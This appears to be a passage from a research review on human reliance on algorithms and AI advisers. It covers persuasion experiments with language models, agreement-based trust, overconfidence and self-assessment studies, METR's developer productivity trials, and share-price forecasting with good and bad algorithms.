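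Researchers who compare judges with an algorithm have the same problem. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each hold 30 of 100 defendants in jail before trial. They agree on 18, the judge alone would hold another 12, and the algorithm alone would hold a different 12. Only the judge's decisions took effect, so researchers can see what happened to the 12 people she released but the algorithm would have held. Suppose five of them broke the terms of their release. To tell who chose better, the researchers also need to know how many of the 12 people whom only the judge held would have done the same. The judge prevented more violations than the algorithm would have if that number is above five, and fewer if it is below five. Researchers can't observe the number because those 12 people were in jail.

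Researchers can estimate how many detained defendants would have broken the terms of bail if released by looking at released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have detained people because of something the records leave out, such as how they behaved in court. If she was right to worry about it, the estimate will be too low and the algorithm will look better than it is. So a person who doubts an algorithm's published advantage over people like her may have good reason to, if the comparison depends on outcomes that nobody saw.

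### When nobody reveals the answers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which language models advised people who, unlike the doctor, who sees some outcomes, saw none. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and participants in the first two experiments got about half of them right.

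They then discussed five of the questions, in separate conversations, with an adviser that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, each adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The share of participants it persuaded in the fifth conversation shows how much they relied on it after seeing its record.

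The table gives these shares for the language models.

| Experiment | Participants saw correct answers | Model always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The first experiment had 123 psychology students, who saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second had 128 and was the same except that participants never saw the answers. Feedback made a difference. Without it, a model that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. But participants felt unsure about the fifth question, so many would have been easy to persuade anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment.

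The third experiment removed that difficulty and randomly assigned its 420 students to get feedback or not. About half talked to the model, and the others only read a one-line hint naming an answer. This time the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The model always argued for the wrong answer to that question, whatever its record.

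The 67% in the table therefore doesn't show good reliance. Those participants had learned that the model was right, and two thirds of them then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of to follow it. Feedback protected the people whose model had always been wrong. Only 21% of them switched to its answer, compared with 48% without feedback. Also without feedback, 38% switched when the model had been right. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so the experiment shows only that people failed to tell the two models apart, not that they prefer the worse one. Fewer people followed hints, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had been right and 6% from one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

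The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers. Of its 386 participants, 263 made the decisions, and all 263 saw the correct answers. Over all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In the final conversation, they agreed 90% of the time with models that had a perfect record, compared with 55% for models that had been right half the time. A perfect record made no reliable difference for human advisers (51% against 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often knew too little to explain even a correct answer convincingly.

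In the first conversation, before anyone could know how good the models were, they persuaded 83% of the participants who had disagreed with them, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Across the experiments, people mostly started with high trust in the models and lost it when they saw evidence of mistakes. If people generally approach language models this way, missing feedback will tend to cause more over-reliance on bad models than under-reliance on good ones.

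People without feedback still noticed some of the mistakes. In the second experiment's first four conversations, the always-right model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the always-wrong model persuaded 53%. But after rejecting a false claim, people were no more sceptical the next time. They reported afterwards that the always-wrong model had said incorrect things more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they rated it no worse than the model that had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was bad.

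The little resistance there was came from people who had been confident and right. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which a model's record couldn't influence the result. They estimate that arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage of only about one percentage point with someone who was 50% confident in her answer, and about 17 points with someone who was 90% confident. So people could detect false claims mainly when they least needed advice.

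Each person had only five conversations, and just four in which to learn about the adviser. Four is far too few to detect the smaller differences in accuracy considered earlier, and may be too few for indirect evidence to build up. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, and the models, unlike ordinary assistants, were instructed to persuade, with false claims if necessary. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how badly people can be misled than of how often it happens.

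Older experiments with human advisers were more encouraging. Jones and colleagues describe two, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in which people adjusted to the quality of advice without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked for the dates of historical events. Someone who doesn't know when the US constitution was signed can still tell that an adviser who says 1450 is unreliable. An adviser can't be so obviously wrong on a question with only two possible answers. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment, people seem to have relied instead on how confidently the adviser agreed with them.

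### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Lu and Yin tested whether people use agreement in this way to judge an algorithm. In their first experiment, 301 people recruited online predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each case, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Nobody told them which predictions were right. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and unsure about the last 10.

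Everyone saw the same cases, and each of the three models was right on 14 of the first 20. But one model gave the majority's answer on all 20, another on 14 and the third on only 8. All three made identical predictions on the last 10 cases, yet people followed a model more if it had agreed with them more often before. They switched to the model's answer in a larger share of initial disagreements after high agreement than after low agreement, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People also thought the agreeable model was more accurate, though it wasn't, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

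There is a sound idea behind this. Suppose a person is right on a share h of two-option questions and the algorithm on a share a, with independent errors. They will then agree on this share of the questions:

agreement = h·a + (1 − h)(1 − a) = (1 − h) + a·(2h − 1)

A person who can't see outcomes can still judge an algorithm by how often it agrees with her. If she is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and her errors are independent of the algorithm's, she will agree with an algorithm that is right 60% of the time on 54% of questions, and with one that is right 90% of the time on 66%. Higher agreement therefore indicates a better algorithm. This method works best on questions where she is almost always right, so it makes sense to look at the answers she is confident about.

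The formula also shows that the method fails if she is right half the time. The last term then disappears, and she will agree with every algorithm on half of the questions, however good it is. This happened to the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The first four conversations covered two questions on which the student had been confidently right and two on which she had been confidently wrong, so a model that was always right and a model that was always wrong would each agree with her twice. The researchers did this deliberately, and they note that it may have stopped participants from learning through agreement. Their finding that people learned nothing without feedback may therefore be too pessimistic for subjects in which people's confident answers are usually right. On these questions, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

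Shared errors do more damage because they make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time must choose between two algorithms. One is also right 70% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as she does. The other is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. She agrees with the first on every question and with the second on 66%. If she takes agreement as a sign of accuracy, she will choose the first, which can't correct any of her mistakes. The second would correctly answer 90% of the questions she gets wrong. As with forecasts, some overlap in errors is normal.

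In Lu and Yin's first experiment, most people were confident but wrong on 6 of the first 20 cases. The model that always matched the majority's answer was wrong on the same 6. The model that matched it least often was right on all 6 but wrong on some other cases. That model could have helped people the most if they could tell when to follow it, but they relied on it less than on the model that repeated their errors.

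Information about accuracy largely removed this effect. In the second experiment, 466 people did the same task but learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. After that, they followed the more accurate models more, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect of its own. With the 80% models, people who had agreed with the model less often even seemed to follow it slightly more, though this could be chance. That would be sensible, because someone who disagrees with an 80%-accurate model on half of the cases can have been right on at most 70% of them, so the model must be better than she is, while someone who disagrees on only a fifth could have been right on anywhere from 60% to all of them. Lu and Yin similarly suggest that people who disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate began to doubt themselves.

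In the third experiment, which again gave no feedback, Lu and Yin varied how confident people felt when they agreed and when they disagreed with the model. They analysed 308 of the 402 participants, to keep the amount of agreement equal between groups. If people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on other cases they felt sure about made them rely on it less. If they had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about, disagreeing on cases they felt sure about made no significant difference. This is worrying because people who feel unsure of a task may keep relying on a model just as much even when it contradicts something they do know.

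The third experiment also asked people to guess both the model's accuracy and their own, which few studies do. The gap between the two guesses varied across the groups much as reliance did. This suggests that people compare themselves with an algorithm, even without feedback, and act on the result to some extent. But agreement and confidence affected both guesses, and neither is a reliable sign of who is right.

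Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much less. (Homophily here means trusting a source more because it resembles oneself.) They asked people online to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years, and analysed 493 participants after excluding 369 who had failed attention checks. The first 15 cases included 10 hard ones. The researchers switched between two real algorithms with nearly identical accuracy so that the one on screen agreed with the participant on 9, 5 or 1 of the hard cases. On the next 15 cases, all participants saw the same algorithm. Earlier agreement had practically no effect on how often their final predictions matched the algorithm's. It made people more confident in their predictions, but only if they had received no outcome feedback.

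The two studies may not conflict. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, while Lu and Yin's first experiment varied it on cases where they were confident. Fogliato and colleagues also showed participants the algorithm's estimated probabilities and told them that these were well calibrated, which gave them another basis for judging it. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. By the formula above, agreement at that level of accuracy carries almost no information about the algorithm, and more agreement is weak evidence that the algorithm is less accurate. People who ignored agreement were therefore right to do so, whether or not they knew why.

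### How people respond to a single recommendation

Agreement also affects how far people revise their estimate in the current case. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid measured this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the recommendations). Their 377 participants each looked at 160 faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. Roughly half had read about the AI's accuracy beforehand, and the others knew nothing about it.

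On average, people moved about seven percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. They hardly moved when it confirmed what they already believed. The average revision was close to zero after an "over 21" recommendation for people who had initially put the probability of "over 21" above about 62%, and after an "under 21" recommendation for those who had put it below about 31%. People moved most when the AI contradicted a belief they had been nearly certain of, and less when they had started near the middle.

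Bayes' rule would normally produce a different pattern. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of people in each age group. After an "over 21" recommendation, someone who starts at 50% should move up 30 points, to 80%. Someone who starts at 5% should move up only about 12 points, to 17%, because she already has strong evidence that the person isn't over 21. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct Bayesian answer when people don't know how accurate the AI is. But the observed pattern also appeared among participants who had been told its accuracy.

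A simpler rule described the average responses better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. In this rule, people move a fixed fraction of the way towards some standard belief that fits the recommendation. If the fraction is a fifth and the standard belief is 80%, someone who starts at 5% moves 15 points and someone who starts at 50% moves 6. Another rule that did well has people keep their belief if it already fits the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way. Individuals varied, and only 47% clearly showed a range in which a confirming recommendation didn't change their belief.

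This resembles how people gave an algorithm's demand forecasts nearly the same weight whether or not they had private information. A person can follow such a rule without any idea how accurate she or the AI is, which may partly explain why participants didn't seem to learn over the 160 rounds.

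## How people judge their own accuracy

To judge whether an algorithm is better than they are, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the algorithm's. Few people track how often their decisions are right, so most rely on impressions, which can be wrong in more than one way.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

In 2008, the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy separated three errors that researchers had all been calling overconfidence. People can overestimate their own score, overestimate how well they do relative to others (called overplacement), or be too certain that a particular answer is right.

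Suppose again that the planner only predicts whether next week's sales will rise or fall. She is right in 60 weeks out of 100, like the average planner at her firm, and the model is right in 70.

If she overestimates her score at 75, and the firm has told her that the model gets 70, she will override the model whenever they disagree. She will then be right in 60 weeks instead of 70. A smaller overestimate, such as 65, would do no harm, because she would still see that the model was better.

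Overplacement, the exaggerated belief that one is better than others, matters when a planner knows a model's accuracy only by comparison with other people. Suppose her firm tells her that the model beats the average planner by ten percentage points. She knows that she gets 60% of her judgments right, but she thinks her colleagues get only 50% right. She concludes that the model also gets 60% right and sees no reason to prefer it to her own judgment.

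She may also know both scores and still be overconfident in particular weeks. Suppose she feels 90% sure in half of all weeks, but is right in only 65% of those. If she overrides the model in those weeks and follows it in the rest, she will be right 67.5% of the time, assuming the model is equally accurate in both halves. She would have been right 70% of the time if she had always followed it.

Misjudging one's own accuracy can also be harmless. If nobody has told the planner how accurate the model is, and she overrates it as much as she overrates herself, she will still rely on whichever of the two forecasts better.

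### An attempt to correct self-assessment

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. Their 249 participants answered four-option logic questions. For each one, they chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. After those six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

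The 101 people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements on average, compared with 53% for people who estimated it correctly and 50% for those who underestimated it. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, overestimators switched 27% of the time, accurate estimators 58% and underestimators 65%. Final accuracy was 45% for overestimators, 61% for accurate estimators and 72% for underestimators.

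Gaole He and colleagues conclude that people rely too little on AI because they overestimate their own competence. But the causation could run the other way, since ignoring good advice lowers a person's score, which makes it more likely that their estimate was too high. If everyone had guessed three out of six, for example, anyone who scored below three would have counted as overestimating. Participants also estimated their score after receiving advice, so we don't know how they rated their unaided skill, which is what they would need to compare with the AI's.

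Half of the participants then got a tutorial in which they answered four more questions, learned the correct answer to each, and read an explanation of each answer they got wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions.

Among the 87 people who had misjudged their score before the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their decisions didn't clearly improve. Those who had overestimated themselves went from 46% correct to 51%, which could be chance, and those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the second group may have come to think too highly of themselves, or lost faith in the AI after seeing it get two of the four tutorial questions wrong.

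Regression to the mean could explain both changes. People who scored below their own estimate had probably been a little unlucky, and people who scored above it a little lucky. On the next six questions, both groups' scores would move towards the overall average of 57% even if the tutorial had no effect. These before-and-after tests can't rule this out because they include only people who got the tutorial. When He and colleagues compared everyone who got the tutorial with everyone who didn't, none of the differences in accuracy or reliance met their threshold for significance.

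They also report that better self-assessment accounts for 59% of the improvement in accuracy among people who had overestimated themselves. But a higher score automatically reduces overestimation, so the two would move together even if better self-assessment did nothing to improve accuracy. The tutorial may well have taught people something about their own ability, but the experiment provides little evidence that this made them better at using the AI.

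### Judging oneself with a chatbot's help

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge themselves and the AI separately. In their first experiment, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT. They had to send it at least one message per problem. Most participants rarely sent more than one, according to Aalto University's announcement of the results, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

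Participants showed signs of all three kinds of overconfidence. They got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. They believed they had done better than about 69% of the other participants, whereas an unbiased group would average 50%. They were also almost as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, giving them average ratings of 77 and 82 on a scale from 0 (unsure) to 100 (certain).

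Their other estimates matter more for reliance. The table compares what participants believed after the test with the actual scores.

| Problems right out of 20 | Believed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 11.6 | about 9.5 |
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The actual score for people working alone comes from 3,543 people in an earlier study, so it is only a guide to what these participants could have done. A few participants must also have entered impossible numbers above 20 for ChatGPT, which slightly raises the average estimate for ChatGPT. Even so, they seem to have overrated themselves by about two problems and ChatGPT by about four. They were right that ChatGPT was better, but they exaggerated the gap. People who are overconfident about themselves can therefore still rely too much on an algorithm if they overrate it even more.

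The second experiment had 452 participants, 207 of whom worked without AI, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment. On average, people with ChatGPT got 13.3 questions right and thought they had got 17.1, while those without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. People overestimated themselves about as much without AI as with it, despite the title of Aalto University's announcement.

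People who gave themselves higher ratings for technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so these ratings account for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation. The links with the other two parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, were weaker. As Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge, the questionnaire also relied on people's own ratings, so it may partly have picked out people who rate themselves highly at everything.

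They also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves most. Using a statistical model, they found it among people working alone but not among those using ChatGPT. One reason may be that ChatGPT's answers brought people's scores closer together, so there was less difference in performance to notice.

A person who works with a chatbot has trouble judging her own ability because the finished work doesn't show what she could have done alone. If she took full credit for her score of 13, she would think she was about as good as ChatGPT, even though most of the 13 may have come from ChatGPT. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, that people think more highly of themselves when their output improves, even if their understanding hasn't. Koch cites a school experiment by Bastani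 and colleagues in which students with a GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but later did 17% worse than a control group without it. Students who judged their ability by their practice work would not have expected the later result.

But participants in the first ChatGPT experiment don't seem to have taken credit for the AI's successes. Before the test, they expected to get 11.64 problems right without AI. After 20 problems with ChatGPT, they thought they would have got 11.61 right without it. They also didn't discover that they were probably overrating themselves. They might start to take credit after using ChatGPT for longer, since people can gradually forget how hard they used to find the work.

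### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People also struggle to judge how much an AI tool helps them, for a similar reason. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

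The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the reduction at 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

This trial measured the benefit of having a tool, so it doesn't show whether the developers or the AI would have done better alone. But the developers had to make a similar comparison. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who remembers the 119 minutes correctly but thinks AI saved her 20% must believe she would have needed about 149 minutes on her own. If the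 developers made this mistake, they underestimated how fast they work without AI. They may instead have misremembered how long the work took, perhaps because waiting for an AI is less tiring than writing code.

Later results are less clear. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for that reason. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was busy, which made their time hard to measure.

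So developers who say today that AI makes them faster may well be right, even though those in the first trial were wrong, but their reports are still poor evidence of how much it helps. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Value differs from speed because AI can change which tasks people take on, but respondents still had to imagine what they would have achieved without it.

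### When people underrate themselves

People sometimes underrate their accuracy too. Most of the students in Liang and colleagues' experiments did so on the hard items. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 37 of the 124 people who later got the tutorial underestimated their score on the first six questions, and 50 overestimated it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, participants predicted their score on a six-item final test. All five groups scored higher on average than they had predicted, by between 0.5 and 0.9 items. The group that had no AI underestimated itself most, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

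Moore and Healy proposed an explanation for when each error occurs. People have only a rough idea of how well they did, so their estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand. They know even less about how others did, so their estimates of others stay even closer to their prior expectations.

Suppose a person expects everyone to get 70% on a test. Her estimate of her own score then moves halfway from 70% to the true score, while her estimate of other people's scores moves only a quarter of the way. If the test is hard and everyone gets 50%, she will put her own score at 60% and theirs at 65%, so she overestimates herself but thinks she is worse than average. If the test is easy and everyone gets 90%, she will guess 80% for herself and 75% for others, so she underestimates herself but thinks she is better than average.

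The same reasoning may apply when people compare themselves with an algorithm. If they know less about its accuracy than about their own, they would tend to think it better than them at tasks that turn out harder than expected and worse at tasks that turn out easier, even if the two were equally accurate. They would then rely on the algorithm too much for hard, unfamiliar tasks and too little for familiar ones. This fits Tse, Hanaki and Mao's finding that people relied less on an algorithm after practising the task, and an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1986) in which people who knew a lot about baseball made less use of a helpful rule.

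The explanation doesn't fit every result. Liang's students should have overestimated themselves on the hard items, but most underestimated themselves. One possible reason is that people who feel they are guessing may forget that a guess between two options is right half the time. People also expect more from some algorithms than from others. If they start out thinking a chatbot is excellent, as the participants in the ChatGPT experiment did, they may rate it too far above themselves even on tasks they know well. The developers in METR's first trial had years of experience with their own code and still thought AI was saving them time.

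## Why people keep relying on an algorithm they outperform

People who overrate an algorithm, as the participants in the ChatGPT experiment did, have an obvious reason to rely on it too much. It is less clear why people would follow an algorithm just after seeing that they had outperformed it. Few experiments could show whether they do, because researchers who revealed an algorithm's accuracy usually chose one that was better than people. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, also tested one that was clearly worse.

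### Forecasting with a good and a bad algorithm

In December 2020, 288 students at Osaka University forecast share prices online. For each forecast, they saw a graph of a real company's closing prices over twelve months, rescaled to start at 100, without the company's name or the dates. They had to forecast the price 30 days after the last one shown.

About half of them had help from a good algorithm and the rest from a bad one. Both were the same neural network, but the researchers trained the good one for 15 passes through the data and the bad one for two. They told students the algorithm's mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of its forecast errors as a percentage of the true price. It was 4.9% for the good algorithm and 18.4% for the bad one.

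One group of students began the main tasks straight away. A second group first practised on ten graphs and then saw how large their own errors had been. A third group did the same but also saw the algorithm's errors on those graphs. Students' errors during practice averaged about 8%, so those who practised could work out that the good algorithm was better than they were, or that the bad one was worse.

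All the students then did two tasks of ten graphs each, in random order. In each task, they forecast all ten prices, saw the algorithm's forecasts and then submitted their final forecasts. In the choosing task, they had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's. In the free task, they could enter any number. They got no feedback during either task. Their bonus depended on one randomly drawn graph and fell by 60 yen for each percentage point of error.

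| Algorithm's stated error | Errors seen in practice | Choosing task: took the algorithm's forecast | Choosing task: first and final error | Free task: weight on the algorithm | Free task: first and final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | No practice | 62% | 7.6%, 6.1% | 0.52 | 8.7%, 7.3% |
| 4.9% | Own | 48% | 6.8%, 6.1% | 0.44 | 8.6%, 7.5% |
| 4.9% | Own and algorithm's | 55% | 6.5%, 5.8% | 0.48 | 8.2%, 7.3% |
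| 18.4% | No practice | 48% | 8.2%, 10.3% | 0.47 | 8.7%, 10.1% |
| 18.4% | Own | 20% | 6.6%, 7.8% | 0.17 | 8.2%, 8.7% |
| 18.4% | Own and algorithm's | 28% | 7.1%, 8.0% | 0.17 | 8.6%, 9.1% |

In all three groups, the good algorithm improved students' forecasts and the bad one made them worse. Each change was statistically reliable.

In the free task, students who had not practised gave the two algorithms almost the same weight, although one's stated error was nearly four times the other's. They seem not to have known how well they could forecast. After each task, they rated their own accuracy relative to the algorithm's, from −5 (much worse) to 5 (much better). In the choosing task, unpractised students gave themselves −1.0 against the good algorithm and −0.7 against the bad one. So they thought the bad algorithm, which missed by 18.4% on average, was slightly better than they were, when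 it was much worse.

Practice corrected most of this. Students who had seen their own errors rated themselves at +1.18 against the bad algorithm in the choosing task, and took its forecast on 20% of graphs where unpractised students took it on 48%. In the free task, the weight on it fell from 0.47 to 0.17. (Students who practised also relied less on the good algorithm in the choosing task, which practice gave them no reason to do.)

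Also seeing the bad algorithm's errors did not reduce students' reliance on it further. They used its forecast slightly more often, on 28% of graphs. Tse and colleagues treat this increase as real, but the adjusted p-value in their appendix is 0.13, so it could be due to chance. The students also had some reason to think better of the algorithm, since its forecasts were off by only 10.1% on the practice graphs.

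An average rating of +1.18 is low for people who had missed by 8% and knew that the algorithm missed by 18.4%. Individual ratings also varied widely. The standard errors imply a spread of about two points, so if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, more than a third of the practised students rated themselves no better than the bad algorithm. If those students took its forecast as often as unpractised students did, they alone could account for most of the remaining reliance in the choosing task. The published averages don't show whether they were the ones who followed it. So the experiment shows that some people kept relying on an algorithm after seeing good evidence that they were better, but not how many of them had accepted that evidence.

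### Can mixing in a worse forecast be defended?

Giving a worse forecaster some weight can improve accuracy, but that can't justify the students' reliance on the algorithm in the choosing task, where they had to pick one number and couldn't combine the two.

Students could still have gained in the choosing task by picking the bad algorithm's forecast on graphs where it happened to be closer, but they don't seem to have managed it. Students who had seen only their own errors missed by 6.6% on their first forecasts, while the bad algorithm missed by 12.4% on the same graphs. Taking its forecast on a random 20% of graphs would have raised their average error by about 1.2 percentage points, and their actual choices raised it by 1.3. Students who had also seen the algorithm's errors chose somewhat better, adding 0.9 points to their error when random picks would have added 1.4.

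The defence is stronger in the free task. By the best-weight formula, someone who misses by 8.2% should give an algorithm that misses by 13.4% a weight of about 0.27 if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, so 0.17 would be a little low. That weight would not increase the person's error as long as the correlation was below about 0.5. But the students' errors rose, from 8.2% to 8.7% in one practised group and from 8.6% to 9.1% in the other.

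One likely reason is that the errors overlapped. The discussion-paper version, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022), lists the prices and the algorithms' forecasts for every graph, which allows a rough check. Suppose a student had simply entered the last price on the graph, which the screen displayed. On 18 of the 20 graphs, that forecast would have missed on the same side as the bad algorithm's. When a share price rose sharply, for example, both were usually too low. Students didn't all stay near the last price, but those who did would have found little to cancel. (They would also have forecast well. Entering the last price every time would have given average errors of 5.8% in the choosing task and 7.0% in the free task, about the same as the good algorithm.)

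Another possible reason is that students varied how much weight they gave the algorithm. If they ignored it on most graphs and adopted its forecast outright on a few, they were not averaging its forecasts with their own in the free task either.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with a mathematical model of a person who receives an AI recommendation. Whether the advice helps depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has. The paper's subtitle mentions correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as separate evidence when they overlap, which fits the free task well. Suppose a student took the stated error of 18.4% at face value, knew that her own was about 8.1%, and assumed that the two were independent. The formula would then give the bad algorithm a weight of 0.16. The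 students who had seen only their own errors gave it 0.17. Few of them can have calculated anything, and the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a sensible person could rely on the bad algorithm about this much without overrating its accuracy, if she wrongly assumed that it had information she lacked.

### How far the result can be trusted

The researchers calculated the bad algorithm's stated error of 18.4% from 5,311 forecasts for large companies in late 2019. On the graphs students saw in the main tasks, its errors were 12.4% and 13.4%. It was still much worse than the students, but relying on it was less foolish than the stated error suggests. The good algorithm's errors in these tasks were 5.9% and 6.9%, higher than stated.

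The participants were students at one Japanese university, and probably few of them had much experience forecasting share prices. They weren't shown the outcomes during the main tasks, so they couldn't notice that the algorithm was making their forecasts worse. Tse and colleagues suggest that over-reliance might fade as people gain experience, or if they had to pay for the advice. But the experience would have to include seeing outcomes, and even that didn't stop some students in Jones and colleagues' experiment from following a model that had always been wrong.

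The instructions may also have encouraged students to rely on the algorithm. Students had to imagine that they were financial advisers whose company had created it, and a new employee might hesitate to reject the company's own tool. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in August and September 2021 with 252 new participants from the same pool and left out both the role and the company.

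The results were much the same. Practised participants took the bad algorithm's forecast on 21% and 27% of graphs, and in the free task they gave it weights of 0.29 and 0.24. Their errors rose in both tasks. In the choosing task, they rose by 1.3 percentage points in each group, about what random picks would have produced. Only one of twelve comparisons with the first experiment showed a reliable difference in reliance, which could easily be chance. In that comparison, participants relied on the bad algorithm more without the company story. The story therefore doesn't explain the over-reliance. The finding has held up twice, though only with the same graphs and similar students.

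### Giving every algorithm about the same weight

Some of the over-reliance may come from a habit that people apply to any algorithm, whatever its quality. For example, a person might always average her own estimate with the algorithm's forecast. The table shows how this affects her accuracy with a good algorithm and with a bad one, if her own errors have a spread of 8 and their correlation with the algorithm's errors is 0.3 in both cases.

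| Spread of the algorithm's errors | Best weight | Her spread at the best weight | Her spread at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 18 | 0.07 | 7.9 | 10.9 |

She gives both algorithms the same weight, which is too little for the good one and too much for the bad one. Relying too much on the bad one is by far the worse mistake, because it leaves her doing much worse than the 8 she would manage alone. With the good one, she misses only a small part of a large improvement and still does much better than 8. So if she has mostly worked with good algorithms, she will see from her own results that settling halfway between her answer and theirs works.

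The unpractised students fit this habit well. They gave the good algorithm a weight of 0.52 and the bad one 0.47, and Tse and colleagues found that neither differed reliably from a half. In the replication, the weights were 0.51 and 0.42, so people may have taken a little notice of the stated error. The practised students fit the habit poorly, because they gave the good algorithm two to three times as much weight as the bad one. This suggests that people move away from a middling weight once they have some idea of their own accuracy.

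People may vary the weight they give an algorithm's advice too little from one case to the next. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this habit naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, and it hurt performance in their demand-forecasting experiment.

In the planner's promotion week, the habit makes her rely too much on a model that is usually better than she is. Suppose the model forecasts 260 crates, which would be about right without the promotion, and she estimates 300 with the promotion. The promotion adds 60 crates, so the best forecast is 320, but averaging her estimate with the model's gives only 280.

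No weighted average of the two forecasts could have given her 320, because 320 lies outside the range between them. She needed to add the effect of the promotion to the model's forecast. People who treat advice as something to average with their own estimate will miss this, however well they judge who is more accurate overall.

The students had no private information of this kind, since they saw only the graph. But their picks in the choosing task hint at the same insensitivity. If they took the bad algorithm's forecast at a roughly steady rate, regardless of the graph, their picks would reduce accuracy about as much as random ones. In three of the four practised groups, the loss of accuracy was about that large.

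### Treating unequal partners as equals

People also tend to weight a human partner's opinion and their own about equally. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) had people in Denmark, Iran and China make joint decisions in a perceptual task. By the researchers' estimates, participants gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, however much their abilities differed. This held even when they received explicit feedback about the gap, and even when they could earn money for accurate joint decisions.

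When partners of different ability give their opinions equal weight, the better one relies too much on the other's opinion and the worse one too little. The better partner then looks modest and the worse one stubborn, although both are doing the same thing.

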